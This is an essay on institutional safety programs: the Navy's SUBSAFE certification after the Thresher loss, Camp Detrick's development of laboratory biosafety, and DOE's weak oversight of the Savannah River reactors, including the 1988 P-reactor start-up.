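SUBSAFE aims to keep seawater out of the submarine and to make sure the boat can recover if water gets in. Other programs handle reactors, weapons and fire. For each class of submarine, engineers mark the parts that matter for these aims in "boundary books", and the program's rules for design, materials, construction and testing apply to those parts. The Navy also changed the equipment, for example by adding an emergency system that sends air to the ballast tanks by a shorter, less restricted route.

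Inside the boundary, every critical part needs "objective quality evidence", meaning a statement of fact about its quality based on observations, measurements or tests that someone else can verify. For a pipe joint, this could include the material record, the test result and the signature of the worker who made it. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy cannot certify work without this evidence, however skilled the worker or good the result. The rule addresses a problem the inquiry had faced: Portsmouth's test records were so poor that the court struggled to work out which of the Thresher's joints the yard had pressure-tested.

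The Navy keeps this evidence for the life of the submarine. If a worker opens a certified system, even for a simple repair, a procedure called re-entry control requires a new record of the work and how it was tested. Crews and shipyards also inspect critical parts at fixed intervals. If they miss an inspection, the Navy can forbid the submarine from diving.

Auditors check both the submarines and the organizations that work on them. Before a new submarine goes to sea, or an existing one returns after more than six months of maintenance, headquarters auditors examine a sample of the work. After long maintenance periods, they also trace at least three critical components in depth, according to a December 2002 NASA report. For a valve, they ask who installed it, who inspected it, whether both people were qualified and where the metal came from. After shorter jobs, the yard and the submarine's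 operating command audit the work themselves. Separate audits examine the procedures of shipyards, contractors, the fleet and headquarters itself.

By 2002 Portsmouth was also much better at passing on bad news. Each year the yard held about 140 formal reviews of mistakes in non-nuclear work, usually within a day or two. If a problem might affect another yard, Portsmouth had to send a warning within 24 hours and a full report within ten days. Under the union agreement, managers could not use a review's results to discipline a worker, though they could discipline someone for failing to report a mistake.

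### Three offices, each able to stop a submarine

Three offices within the Navy's shipbuilding command share the decision to certify a submarine. The program manager is responsible for cost and schedule. The technical authority, a group of senior engineers, is responsible for the standards. The safety and quality office runs SUBSAFE and checks that everyone has complied.

Suppose that a month before sea trials, an auditor finds no record of a pressure test for a valve on a seawater pipe. The program manager cannot waive the requirement, even if confident that the valve is fine. The yard can repeat the test, or the manager can ask the technical authority to accept the valve as it is. The authority's engineers would need a sound technical reason to agree, and the safety office would also have to agree. NASA found that the Navy rarely grants such waivers for new submarines. For a submarine already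 in service, the technical authority may accept a fault temporarily but limit the boat's depth or speed until the yard fixes the fault.

If the three still disagree, the submarine does not sail. The program manager must present the evidence to a certifying admiral in front of representatives of the other two offices, and needs their agreement. Any of them can halt the process until the problem is resolved, and the admiral must discuss any dissent before approving the trials. After the trials, the submarine goes through a second review before it can operate without restrictions. In 1962, work on the Thresher had continued because the shipyard said nothing, but under SUBSAFE a missing record or signature stops the process. NASA summed up the arrangement as "no certification, no submarine." It also helps protect the safety office's budget, because a cut that slows certification delays submarines.

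The safety office is less independent than this suggests. In 2002 it reported to the deputy commander for submarines, as did the managers of submarines already in service. That admiral, Phil Davis, was also the executive in charge of acquiring new submarines. The office therefore did not answer to the program managers whose work it checked, but it did answer to an officer responsible for output. It had the power to refuse certification, but it met only part of the definition of internal safety authority. Sullivan gave Congress no examples of the office using that power.

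At Naval Reactors, by contrast, the safety section has no veto and works through the same concurrence system as every other section. The two approaches may help prevent different kinds of failure. Naval Reactors makes many difficult design decisions in one small headquarters, where the engineers who make them can also judge their safety. SUBSAFE has to make sure that thousands of workers at many sites follow existing standards, and an inspector with no stake in the schedule is well placed to catch departures. The contrast is only partial, since Naval Reactors also keeps its own inspectors at the shipyards.

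NASA expected the safety offices in its human spaceflight programs to advise projects, do technical work for them and check them independently. These roles sometimes conflicted. Program managers could also negotiate their own safety requirements, which SUBSAFE does not allow.

### The record, and a relapse in the 1980s

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more in the next 40 years, but by Sullivan's account it lost one. Some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway, since the earlier period includes the much cruder submarines of the First World War. But the change is large, and no certified submarine had been lost when he testified in 2003.

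The exception was USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. It did not have SUBSAFE certification, and Sullivan said the evidence indicated a cause the program would not have prevented. That is the Navy's judgment of its own program, and there were no survivors to question. Even if it is right, a nuclear submarine was still at sea without certification five years after the Thresher sank, so the program did not yet cover every crew exposed to the hazard.

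The program's discipline also weakened with time. In 1984 the Navy ordered a full evaluation of SUBSAFE, and in September 1985 it set up the safety and quality office as an independent organization. Its audits found discrepancies, and a series of SUBSAFE component failures raised further doubts. A group of senior specialists reviewed the program between 1986 and 1988, with added urgency after the Challenger accident. They found complacency "fostered by past success" and a lax attitude toward keeping submarines in their approved condition. People had begun to treat standards as goals, as the court of inquiry had found at Portsmouth in 1963.

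The Navy revised the SUBSAFE manual, and Sullivan described the lessons as mandatory compliance and a safety organization with enough authority to resist outside pressure. SUBSAFE had audits and written requirements from 1963 but no independent office until 1985, so that office cannot explain the program's good record before then. However, the lapses that led to its creation suggest that the earlier checks were not enough to keep standards from slipping.

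This time the Navy found the drift without losing a submarine, and it has since tried to keep the memory of the Thresher vivid. At annual training, headquarters staff listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and the instructors remind them that people were dying as it happened. *A Culture of Safety* (Eccles, 2014), a presentation by a retired rear admiral, still listed complacency among the program's main challenges, along with ignorance and arrogance. In 2003, Sullivan feared that further staff cuts would leave too few experts to oversee the work properly. The command had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998, for a net gain of only 300.

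## Camp Detrick: how a secret biological weapons laboratory developed modern biosafety

In the spring of 1943 the US Army began turning a small airfield in Frederick, Maryland, into Camp Detrick, the center of its secret biological weapons research until 1969. Unlike SUBSAFE, which mostly enforces standards that engineers already understand, Camp Detrick's safety staff had few standards to enforce, because nobody knew how most laboratory infections happened.

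The fullest account of what they did is Arnold Wedum's *Safety Program at Camp Detrick, 1944 to 1953* (1953), which the Army kept secret until 1979. Wedum, a physician and bacteriologist, became safety director soon after the Second World War and held the job for the rest of the weapons program. He was writing for the people who ran the program and wanted more staff and equipment from them, so he had reason to emphasize shortages, but also to claim that his methods worked.

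### Containment for the sake of secrecy

Open science had not solved the problem of laboratory infections. By 1940, 2,456 laboratory workers in the United States had caught the germs they were handling and 164 of them had died, according to Invention and Technology's *Why There Hasn’t Been An Anthrax Outbreak*. Journals published accounts of such cases, but hardly anyone worked full-time on preventing them. Microbiologists generally accepted infection as a risk of the work and relied on their own skill to avoid it.

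Camp Detrick set up a safety division in August 1943, and a year later the division had 86 people, about 4 percent of everyone at the camp. *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War* (Vogel, 2021), a history of the program's scientists, attributes this partly to concern for the staff and the town of Frederick, and partly to an obsession with secrecy. An outbreak in Frederick would have brought publicity. Even one worker who was infected or had unusual vaccinations could have revealed the program, so staff could not donate blood and had to clear any medical treatment with the camp's doctors. The Army also prepared for secret burials.

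Secrecy therefore gave the Army a strong reason to stop germs from escaping the camp, but a weaker one to protect its own workers from infection. The wartime safety division built incinerators for exhaust air, sterilized sewage and made staff shower and change clothes, but it largely left researchers to devise their own precautions inside the laboratories. Vogel counts around 70 confirmed infections during the war and its immediate aftermath, none of them fatal. That may have been normal or even low for such work at the time, but he judges that the division largely failed by the standards it held ten years later.

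Even a simple safety lesson could spread slowly. Laboratory workers commonly filled pipettes, glass tubes for moving small amounts of liquid, by sucking on the end. This caused several early infections at Camp Detrick. A Navy laboratory working on defenses against biological weapons banned the practice in 1943, but Camp Detrick did not ban it until 1950.

### Accident reports and re-enactments

Staff reported accidents to the safety division from the start of the research in 1943. One purpose was early treatment, which might prevent an illness or make it milder. The division investigated each reported accident and wrote up the significant ones in detail. From October 1943 to April 1953, it recorded 340 accidents that exposed 604 people.

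Wedum's staff warned that these figures were "only indicative" because some supervisors reported much more conscientiously than others. The figures still show a rise, from about 32 reports a year up to the end of 1951 to 52 in 1952 and 27 in the first four months of 1953. Dangerous work was also increasing, so some of the rise must reflect more accidents. But hospital cases fell after 1951 while reports rose, as we would expect in an organization that is learning if Cooke is right about incident reporting.

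Staff seem to have had little to fear from reporting exposures. Barbeito and Kruse recall in *A History of the American Biological Safety Association* that by 1957 staff knew the laboratories would never act against anyone who reported one. Both had worked in safety at the site, and insiders were proud of this policy, so their account may be biased in its favor.

Even with honest reporting, the laboratories could explain only a minority of infections. *Biological Safety in the Animal Laboratory* (1963) reports that 30 percent of the infections in the division's records for 1950 to 1956 had a known cause. An exhaustive investigation of cases from 1955 to 1957 raised the share to only 35 percent. By contrast, the laboratories knew the cause of every mechanical or chemical injury that led to lost working time. A worker notices a cut or a burn, but may breathe in bacteria without noticing and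 fall ill three weeks later.

The division therefore had to look for hazards in work that appeared to have gone well. Wartime researchers had used high-speed photography to show that blowing out a pipette or pulling a stopper from a flask threw tiny droplets into the air. After the war, Wedum's staff repeated common laboratory tasks with organisms they considered harmless and used air samplers and swabs to detect what escaped. They found that syringes, blenders and centrifuges could all contaminate the air, so a worker could breathe in germs even while following the usual procedure correctly.

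They used the same method to re-enact accidents. In one early case, someone caught psittacosis, a lung disease usually spread by birds, after opening a small box with a broken tube inside. Staff repeated the accident with a virus that infects only bacteria and found that opening the box could have spread a lot of infectious material.

Barbeito and Kruse describe a later re-enactment that covered nearly every step of the learning loop. Someone dropped a glass culture dish, and five people became infected with tularemia, a bacterial disease that can cause pneumonia. Two of them fell ill. Investigators then dropped 20 glass dishes carrying a harmless organism and recovered it from the air in a hallway 70 feet away. They also found that spraying disinfectant on the broken dishes stirred more of the organism into the air. Plastic dishes released less when dropped. The laboratories switched to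 plastic and told staff to clean up spills by flooding them and laying down towels soaked in disinfectant. Two of the investigators, Barbeito and Robert Alg, published the experiment with Wedum in 1961, so any hospital laboratory could adopt the same changes.

But re-enactments took time, and Wedum never had enough people. In 1953 he listed four areas where his division was doing too little: re-enactments, safety checks on new buildings, tests of the vaccines employees were receiving, and routine safety control in the laboratories.

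### Better pipettes and sealed cabinets

By 1953 staff had developed or adopted at least eight devices for filling a pipette safely. Some used a rubber bulb, a piston or a vacuum line. With the most common device, workers still sucked by mouth, but through a tube with a cotton filter that kept the liquid away from them. People who used it thought it was faster and less tiring than sucking directly on the pipette. Once the division made such devices compulsory, accidents in which workers sucked liquid into their mouths, which had been among the most frequent in the early years, almost disappeared.

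The ventilated safety cabinet was a bigger change. The German bacteriologist Robert Koch had built a glazed box with sleeves for his arms in the nineteenth century, and an American drug company had designed a ventilated version in 1909, but both leaked. Camp Detrick engineered cabinets that worked, tested them and installed them as standard equipment.

The ordinary type, called Class I, was a stainless steel box with a glass window between the worker's face and the work. A fan drew air away from the worker and through a spun-glass filter. Depending on the danger, the worker could leave the front open, reach through two holes or attach long rubber gloves to the holes. The laboratories had 62 of these cabinets in 1953. For the most persistent organisms they used a gas-tight version, called Class III, with permanently attached gloves and stricter treatment of the exhaust air. Wedum concluded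 from contamination elsewhere on the site that only a completely closed system could contain such organisms.

Staff checked the airflow in each new cabinet before anyone could use it and again every three months. To find leaks in gas-tight equipment, they filled it with Freon, a refrigerant gas, and moved an electronic detector along the outside.

These tests found many faults. In one building, where researchers exposed animals to airborne germs inside a huge steel sphere, 64 gas tests over about two years detected 258 leaks, 199 of them in gloves. Only one person in the building caught an infection during 25 months of operation, and that came from a needle. In another building, a worn-out exposure chamber leaked so badly that it infected two people in 1953. The laboratories replaced it and began testing the chambers for leaks every day.

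### A comparison between buildings

Wedum counted the people who went to the hospital with infections caught at the laboratories. There were 10 in 1947 and 1948 together, 14 in 1949, 15 in 1950, 28 in 1951, 22 in 1952 and 7 in the first months of 1953. He attributed the rise to more work with infectious organisms and the fall to the cabinets, which became common in 1951.

The totals alone are weak evidence for that. Seven cases by the spring of 1953 is a pace of close to 20 a year, not much better than 1952. The figures are counts, not rates, and they leave out 14 infections caused by a vaccine that the laboratories gave employees. Investigators traced those infections to a faulty method of inactivating the virus.

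The differences between buildings are more persuasive. Not every building got cabinets at the same time, so the site accidentally ran something close to an experiment:

| Building | Protective equipment | Infections in 1952 and early 1953 |
|---|---|---|
| Plague laboratory | Well equipped | None |
| Laboratory serving a pilot plant | Well equipped | None |
| Laboratory handling many organisms | Well equipped, with gas-tight cabinets | One |
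| Test sphere | Well equipped | One, from a needle |
| Virus pilot plant, virus laboratory and tularemia laboratory | Little or no ventilated-cabinet equipment | Continuing, "with monotonous regularity" |

The diseases each building worked on can't explain the whole difference, although some diseases spread more easily in a laboratory than others. Workers in the specialized tularemia building kept catching tularemia, while two of the well-equipped buildings also handled it and had only the one needle injury between them.

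Staff in another building, T-430, worked on brucellosis, a disease that can cause months of fever. It had caused 81 known infections at the site since 1943, including repeat infections in four people. After the building got its cabinets, everyone there worked with the organism for 16 months without a case. Six people elsewhere on the site caught brucellosis in 1952, so the disease had not simply become harder to catch.

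The comparison cannot separate the effect of the cabinets from the effect of the people who ran the buildings. Wedum described the successful buildings as both well equipped and well supervised, and wrote that some supervisors in the other buildings were not cooperating fully on safety. A supervisor who pressed for cabinets probably also enforced the rules about using them. Wedum thought no equipment could make up for careless supervision.

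Vaccines may also explain the later record, but they do not explain what happened in T-430. At a meeting in 1960, staff attributed a large fall in infections to improved experimental vaccines, and they may well have been right about the late 1950s. In the early 1950s, however, Wedum found that several vaccines made an illness milder without reliably preventing it, and there was no good vaccine for brucellosis.

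### What Wedum could refuse

Wedum knew how to prevent many of the infections that were still happening, but he could not get the equipment installed fast enough. The engineering division was short of staff. Outside contractors could not easily take over, because the work required a long series of vaccinations and carried a risk of illness that deterred most of them.

He described the result as a "hard choice" between letting more employees fall ill from preventable causes and ordering the work to stop. He would tolerate some existing operations if there was a definite prospect of making them safer, but he would not agree to any new hazardous operation unless it had adequate protection from the start.

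For example, if a group had worked on one disease at open benches for three years and was waiting for cabinets, Wedum might let it continue, but he would not let it start on a second dangerous disease at those benches. The rule was a compromise with the weapons program, since stopping existing work would have disrupted the program more than delaying new work. It also left the people in the older buildings facing risks that Wedum would not have accepted for a new project.

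The refusals restricted research. Wedum reported that a lack of safety equipment was preventing complete programs in three new areas, and that the laboratories could not permit important parts of that work in their existing buildings. These restrictions are better evidence of internal safety authority than a written veto power would be. But Wedum was not fully independent, because he headed one division of the same laboratories whose other divisions did the weapons research.

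He also had less control over daily behavior than over new projects. He complained of supervisors who failed to enforce the rules, showed little initiative or put up "passive resistance to safety". One of his section chiefs thought newly promoted young men were often careless because they had too little experience of life to understand what serious illness or death would mean for the people under them. People did not always use new safety equipment when the division announced it, so in several cases his staff went around the laboratories and replaced the old items with the new ones.

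A safety council with a member from each part of the laboratories began meeting in early 1953. In April, 73 percent of the members attended, and Wedum wrote to the rest about their absence. He was also planning to drop formal bacteriology classes for employees because his staff could not keep up with the demands of new buildings and programs. He still thought cooperation had improved distinctly over the past year, and several research divisions had begun designing their own protective equipment.

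### How the methods left the secret world

The weapons program's purpose and results were secret, but publishing research on safer laboratory equipment and techniques revealed little about either. Wedum published an article on pipetting devices in a medical journal in 1950, and his colleagues published papers on the hazards of common techniques in 1952 and of high-speed blenders in 1953. Readers could repeat the experiments without knowing what else the laboratory did. The division also made training films with help from the Public Health Service.

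In November 1953, Wedum criticized his profession's attitude as well as its equipment. Medicine had long honored researchers who died of the diseases they studied, and he called for "an equal pride in our efforts to prevent such martyrdom". He said it was out of date to expect scientists or their assistants to catch the disease they were investigating.

Safety staff also needed a way to learn from other secret sites. On April 18, 1955, 14 people from Camp Detrick, the Pine Bluff production plant in Arkansas and the Dugway testing ground in Utah met for the first biological safety conference. Everyone needed a secret clearance, and security officers had to approve each paper in advance. The participants discussed leaking gloves, disinfectants, air sampling and occupational illnesses. The meetings gave three sites with the same hazards a regular way to share what they had learned, which compartmentalization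 and distance might otherwise have prevented.

The conferences opened gradually. In 1957 the organizers added unclassified sessions, and a safety director from an Agriculture Department laboratory attended. From 1964 the presentations contained no classified material, and the National Institutes of Health and the Communicable Disease Center, now the CDC, sent representatives for the first time. Federal officials were also clearing older safety studies for publication. By 1966 the participants included universities, hospitals, private laboratories and 17 government installations, according to Kruse and Barbeito's *A History of the American Biological Safety Association*.

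The conferences eventually grew into the American Biological Safety Association (ABSA), the field's professional body. According to ABSA's *Biosafety Honor Awards*, Wedum later advised the National Institutes of Health on safe practice in recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. Laboratories still handle some of the most dangerous viruses in gas-tight cabinets developed from Camp Detrick's.

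Outsiders benefited from the laboratory's methods well before they could examine its record. The 1953 report, which included infections by building and complaints about supervisors, stayed secret for another 26 years. During that time, hospitals could copy the laboratory's cabinets, but independent scientists could not check how well the cabinets had worked at Camp Detrick or ask why some buildings still lacked them.

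### Infections that continued

Infections continued despite the cabinets. In 1951 William Boyles became the first person to die of a disease caught at Camp Detrick, after inhaling anthrax. A 1997 review of biological warfare by Christopher, Cieslak and colleagues in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* reported 456 infections at the site over the whole weapons program and three deaths: Boyles, a second anthrax victim in 1958 and someone who died of viral encephalitis in 1964. It put the rate at fewer than 10 infections per million hours worked, lower than at other laboratories at the time.

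The total suggests Wedum was too hopeful in 1953 when he wrote that infections might soon approach "the vanishing point". The cases he listed by disease add up to about 200. If the later count used a similar definition, around 250 more people became infected over the next 16 years. Although the laboratories made their work much safer, they continued to do a great deal of it.

Wedum also recorded infections in the wives of two employees. One, who did not work in the virus building, apparently caught psittacosis from her husband soon after he left the hospital. The other did not work at Camp Detrick at all. She caught Q fever, a bacterial disease that usually comes from farm animals, although her husband, who worked in the virus laboratory, had not been ill. Neither woman had been vaccinated. The elaborate treatment of air and sewage could not stop an employee from carrying an organism home,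 and the people of Frederick knew too little about the work to ask whether they might be infected too.

The United States ended its offensive program in 1969, and the Army's Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases now does defensive research at the site, which has been called Fort Detrick since 1956. In 2010 the National Research Council expressed confidence in the institute's safety procedures but criticized the Army's assessment of a planned new building. According to Safety+Health's *Research council issues report on Army biocontainment labs*, the Army had concluded that an accident would pose no threat to people nearby, but the council calculated that exposures could be significantly higher than the Army had estimated.

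In May 2018 flooding damaged the steam plant that sterilized the institute's wastewater, and the institute switched to a chemical system. CDC inspectors found problems with the new system and staff who did not consistently follow safety procedures. In July 2019 the CDC, which by then had the legal power to inspect and close such laboratories, ordered the institute to stop its work on the most dangerous pathogens. The institute reported no infections and no release outside its laboratories. It resumed some of the work that November and the rest in the spring of 2020. Wedum's division had also found faults in the camp's sewage treatment in the late 1940s, but no outside agency then had the power to keep the laboratories closed until the Army fixed those faults.

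## Savannah River and Rocky Flats: weapons plants that policed themselves

DOE, which shares responsibility for Naval Reactors, also owned the plants that made material for nuclear weapons. Both programs worked in secret and neither needed a civilian license, so secrecy alone can't explain why their safety records differ so much.

The Savannah River Plant, on 310 square miles of South Carolina, had five production reactors, which make plutonium or tritium for weapons. The chemical company DuPont built the plant in the early 1950s and ran it until 1989. At Rocky Flats, northwest of Denver, workers shaped plutonium into weapon parts, first under Dow Chemical and from 1975 under Rockwell International.

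### Owner, customer and judge

The government decided how much material it needed, paid contractors to make it and judged whether they made it safely. Congress had wanted military nuclear plants kept strictly separate from civilian ones, so DOE answered only to itself on safety, according to Physics Today's *Perils of Aging US Weapons Plants Stir Outrage*. The NRC, which could fine or close a commercial reactor, had no authority at Savannah River. DOE had an office at each plant but largely left safety to the contractor.

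DOE's official policy was that its plants should be at least as safe as comparable commercial ones. In July 1988 GAO found that the department had not determined which commercial rules the policy referred to. DuPont had last compared its reactors with commercial ones in detail in 1967. When DOE checked the reactors against 55 commercial design practices in 1987, they fell short on 16. For example, nobody had shown that the computers controlling the backup shutdown system would survive an earthquake.

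Safety also ranked low at headquarters. From 1981 to 1984 the assistant secretary responsible for it also oversaw the national petroleum reserves and planning for energy emergencies. Energy Secretary John Herrington created a separate office for environment, safety and health in 1985, but GAO pointed out that a later secretary could demote it again, because no law required DOE to have the office.

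The contractors had less money at stake than an ordinary company would. The government reimbursed their costs. DuPont had taken on Savannah River reluctantly and accepted no fee, according to Remick's *No "Runaway," No Cover-Up at Savannah River* (1988). Rockwell could earn award fees at Rocky Flats, depending on how DOE rated its performance. Neither company faced ruin from a nuclear accident, because the government indemnified its weapons contractors against claims under the Price-Anderson Act. Congress had passed the act to protect a young nuclear industry from devastating claims, according to Palca's *Act limiting nuclear liability heads for home strait* (1988).

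The indemnity weakened one of the usual reasons for preventing accidents. But profit probably doesn't explain what went wrong at Savannah River, because DuPont earned no more by running a reactor harder.

### A reactor that would not stay at power

By 1988 only three of the five Savannah River reactors were still in use. The fullest account of the trouble at one of them, P-reactor, is *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-reactor at Savannah River, S.C.* (Peach, 1988), testimony by a senior GAO official.

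P-reactor had been making tritium since June 1987. On April 10, 1988, DOE shut it down to check whether its supports met earthquake standards. DOE expected this to take two weeks, but engineers found more problems than they had anticipated, and the shutdown lasted four months. The reactor already held about 70 percent of the tritium it was due to make. No Savannah River reactor had ever stood idle for so long with so much tritium in its core.

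Tritium decays into helium-3, which absorbs neutrons very readily. Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so P-reactor lost a little under 2 percent of its tritium in four months. Helium-3 accumulates in an idle reactor because there are too few neutrons to turn it back into tritium, as happens when the reactor is running. The operators would therefore have to pull the control rods out farther than usual to start the chain reaction.

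The DuPont engineer who predicted where the rods would be when the reactor became critical did not allow for the helium-3. The engineer also misjudged the effect of xenon and samarium, two other neutron absorbers left from earlier operation, and omitted three control rods that were still in the core. Nobody reviewed the calculation. DuPont's procedures called for a review when the contents of the core changed, such as when workers loaded new fuel, but nobody considered that the core might have changed by itself. DOE's own readiness review concentrated on the earthquake repairs.

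The start-up began early on Sunday, August 7. At about 11:10 a.m. the rods reached the position where the reactor was predicted to go critical, but it did not. The shift supervisor and the engineer discussed this briefly, and the operators kept withdrawing rods while the engineer began rechecking the figures. The reactor became critical at noon. The difference between the predicted and actual critical positions was worth about $4 of reactivity.

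Operators normally raise a reactor's power by adding a few cents of reactivity at a time. The unexplained $4 was about one and a half times the largest discrepancy anyone had seen at Savannah River, and almost three times the unexplained discrepancy that would force a commercial reactor to shut down.

That evening the control room supervisor mentioned the missed prediction in a routine call to DuPont's operations superintendent. The superintendent did not think it was a safety issue, because he knew of no way for so much reactivity to be hidden and then reappear. He turned out to be right, since a shortfall in reactivity makes a reactor sluggish and helium-3 would not vanish from the core in an instant. But nobody knew on Sunday evening that helium-3 was the cause, and the superintendent was treating his failure to think of a dangerous explanation as evidence that there wasn't one. If something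 that could leave the core suddenly had been absorbing the neutrons, the missing $4 of reactivity could have returned all at once, and power would have risen too fast for anyone to prevent serious damage.

By the next morning the operators had reached 90 percent of the permitted power. The limit was about half of what the reactor's design allowed, because of doubts about the emergency cooling system. Xenon then built up, as it normally does after a start-up, and absorbed still more neutrons. By 4 p.m. power was falling. At 2:30 a.m. on August 9, an operations supervisor telephoned a technical supervisor at home, who told him to keep pulling rods. Shortly before 5 a.m., with the main control rods out as far as the procedures allowed and power still dropping, the operators shut the reactor down.

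### From restart to shutdown in eight days

DuPont had an explanation within hours. A physicist at its laboratory calculated that the helium-3 accounted for about $2 of reactivity. Managers from DuPont and DOE's local office met at four that afternoon and by six had agreed to restart the reactor.

Nobody at either organization had reviewed the physicist's analysis, and DuPont did not document the method until after the meeting. The DOE manager relied on his safety branch, which supported DuPont's explanation. The head of that branch later told GAO that his staff had neither the expertise nor the resources to verify it. DOE staff knew that the original calculation contained other errors but did not ask how large they were. They learned on August 15 that the full discrepancy was $4, not $2.

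The headquarters safety office had representatives at the plant, but nobody invited them to the meeting. The local manager called this an oversight. At the meeting, DOE told DuPont that operators should in future pause when they met something they could not explain. It also said it wanted to hear about odd events sooner, but it set no deadline and did not define an odd event.

The reactor became critical on August 10 close to the newly predicted position. Later that morning its power drifted up by 0.5 to 2 percent, depending on the account, and an operator corrected it immediately. The press described a power surge and a "runaway" reactor. Remick, who led a subcommittee that investigated the drift, compared it to a car's cruise control letting the speed rise from 50 to 51 miles per hour. Peach agreed that it was too small to be a safety concern. But DOE's local office learned of the drift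 only on August 11, from DuPont's daily report, and nobody had established its cause by the end of September.

A team from the headquarters safety office reached the plant on August 12 and interviewed the people involved. Technical and operating staff said they would handle the same situation the same way again. On August 15 the team recommended shutting the reactor down.

The assistant secretary in charge of safety could order a shutdown only if he found a "clear and present danger". He told GAO that on August 16 he had decided the situation met this test and had asked his staff to draft an order. The team at the plant did not realize he agreed with them. They believed the rest of the department had settled on sending DuPont a stern letter, felt "backed in a corner" and withdrew their recommendation. When the assistant secretary heard this, he dropped the order.

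DOE also had an advisory committee on nuclear safety, chaired by John Ahearne, a former chairman of the NRC. Ahearne first heard about the start-up from a newspaper reporter, a week after DOE learned of it. On August 17 he told the assistant secretary that it would be best to shut the reactor down, and the assistant secretary passed this on to the local manager as advice. Local officials said they had already decided to do so. DOE had just given DuPont its letter demanding answers within 48 hours, and DuPont had responded by proposing a shutdown. The reactor was shut down that evening.

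GAO concluded that the events had posed no danger to workers or the public. A DOE source had told Physics Today that the episode was a "complete collapse" of safety. That phrase exaggerates the physical risk but describes the decisions more fairly, because at each stage someone accepted a conclusion without being able to check it. DuPont eventually proposed the shutdown, so DOE did not have to order it.

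DOE expected the shutdown to last 48 days. Three years later all three reactors were still closed, according to Physics Today.

### Advice from 1981

DOE had known about several of these weaknesses for years. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, it set up a task force to consider the lessons for its own reactors. In 1981 the task force advised DOE to teach Savannah River's operators and supervisors more about how reactors behave. It also concluded that DOE relied too heavily on contractors to assure safety. In an October 1986 appraisal, DOE's safety office found that operators' knowledge of reactor physics and heat transfer was still below the norm, and it repeated the advice on training. DuPont had provided some training by 1988 but did not plan to start a full program until the third quarter of 1989.

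The 1986 appraisal also recommended better technical specifications, the rules that set a reactor's operating limits. Unlike commercial specifications, Savannah River's did not require operators to compare predicted and actual reactivity during a start-up and to act if the two differed by too much. DuPont argued that its start-ups were so slow and methodical that operators did not need such a rule, but officials from the NRC and DOE's safety office told GAO that the comparison was always a useful warning. DuPont postponed the revision from October 1988 to March 1989, and the person responsible doubted that he would meet the new date. Peach reported that "higher priority work" had delayed action on both recommendations, and believed that DOE could have avoided the August events by acting on them.

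In October 1987, a National Research Council committee gave a broader warning. Herrington had asked the council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences, to review the production reactors after the Chernobyl disaster. The committee, led by the physicist and lawyer Richard Meserve, found that DOE had not set clear safety goals, had skimped on improvements and had neglected to supervise its contractors. About 200 reactor incidents still had no known cause or remedy. According to Physics Today, the committee described safety oversight as "ingrown and largely outside the scrutiny of the public". GAO reports that the committee also found that people at the plants were confused and disagreed about the basic safety objective.

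DOE did act on some of this. It closed the N-reactor at Hanford in Washington State, which resembled Chernobyl's reactors in some respects, and halved the power of the Savannah River reactors. It created Ahearne's committee because the National Research Council had recommended independent oversight. But GAO warned in July 1988 that the committee was too weak, because the energy secretary appointed its members, DOE paid for it, and the department did not have to respond to its recommendations. The P-reactor start-up a month later showed that DOE also did not always keep the committee informed.

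Herrington's most useful step may have been hiring people from outside the weapons program. Alvarez (2022), in *Savannah River*, recalls that the safety experts who investigated P-reactor had come from the NRC and the nuclear Navy and were appalled by what they saw. Alvarez was not a neutral witness, since he was then investigating DOE for a Senate committee and had long campaigned against the plant, but the experts said much the same in public. Robert Keller, a nuclear Navy veteran among them, told Congress that the attitude to safety at the plant was "seat-of-the-pants or cavalier", according to press reports reprinted in the Congressional Record (1988).

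Richard Starostecki, whom Herrington had hired from the NRC, wrote in September 1988 that some senior DOE managers presumed the reactors were safe unless someone showed otherwise. After the Thresher sank, the Navy had adopted the opposite presumption for its submarines. Starostecki compared the managers' attitude to the space program's before the Challenger accident.

### Thirty incidents on one list

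While Senate staff were preparing for a hearing on P-reactor on September 30, someone slipped Alvarez a DuPont document. G. C. Ridgely, a technical supervisor, had written the 19-page memorandum in August 1985. It summarized 30 "reactor incidents of greatest significance" at Savannah River between 1957 and 1985. The New York Times described four of the worst, in stories that the Congressional Record reprints:

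| Date | Reactor | What happened | What staff did |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1960 | L | Power rose ten times faster than the safe rate during a restart | Broke numerous procedures |
| May 1965 | C | About 2,100 gallons of cooling water leaked onto the floor | Disregarded an alarm for 15 minutes |
| November 1970 | K | A rod that supplies neutrons for start-up melted and contaminated a nearby room | Ignored a radiation alarm for two hours; 900 people then spent three months cleaning up |
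| December 1970 | C | Fuel melted during a start-up | Tried three more times to start the reactor after it had shut itself down because of low water flow |

Another DuPont engineer, Frederick Christensen, described a 1965 coolant leak, perhaps the same one, in a memo he wrote when he retired in 1981. A foreman tried to stop the leak by shutting off the reactor's water, which could have caused a steam explosion. Christensen wrote that "one trained man stood between us and disaster," referring to the senior supervisor who prevented the foreman from doing so.

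Savannah River did badly at preventing a known failure from recurring. In both December 1970 and August 1988, operators persisted with a start-up without finding out why the reactor was not behaving as expected. The physical causes were different, but the operators made much the same mistake, even though DuPont had a written description of the 1970 case.

DOE first said that it had not known about the incidents until the August investigation. A few days later it withdrew that statement and cleared DuPont of hiding anything. DuPont had described the incidents in its regular reports to DOE's office in Aiken, near the plant, but the information had apparently never reached the energy secretary or his deputies. Ridgely's memorandum had also gone to Aiken, and nobody had acted on it.

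Remick, who was vice chairman of the plant's Reactor Safety Advisory Committee, added that the list was never a secret exposed by a whistleblower. The committee had asked staff to make a formal attempt to learn from past incidents, and DuPont prepared the list in response. DuPont discussed it with the committee in 1986 and later presented the information to a National Academy of Sciences committee. Remick had an interest in defending a committee he helped run, but DOE's own account supports him on the main point, that DuPont had reported the incidents.

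DuPont, the local DOE office and at least two expert committees had information about the incidents, but headquarters safety staff and the public did not. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the AEC from 1961 to 1971, did not recall hearing about many of them. Robert Seamans, who later ran the agency that came between the AEC and DOE, suggested to Physics Today that local officials had kept quiet to avoid worrying administrators, attracting blame, alarming the neighbors or casting doubt on the supply of plutonium and tritium. A DOE spokesman blamed a habit, dating from the Manhattan Project, of treating any disclosure of an incident as harmful to national security.

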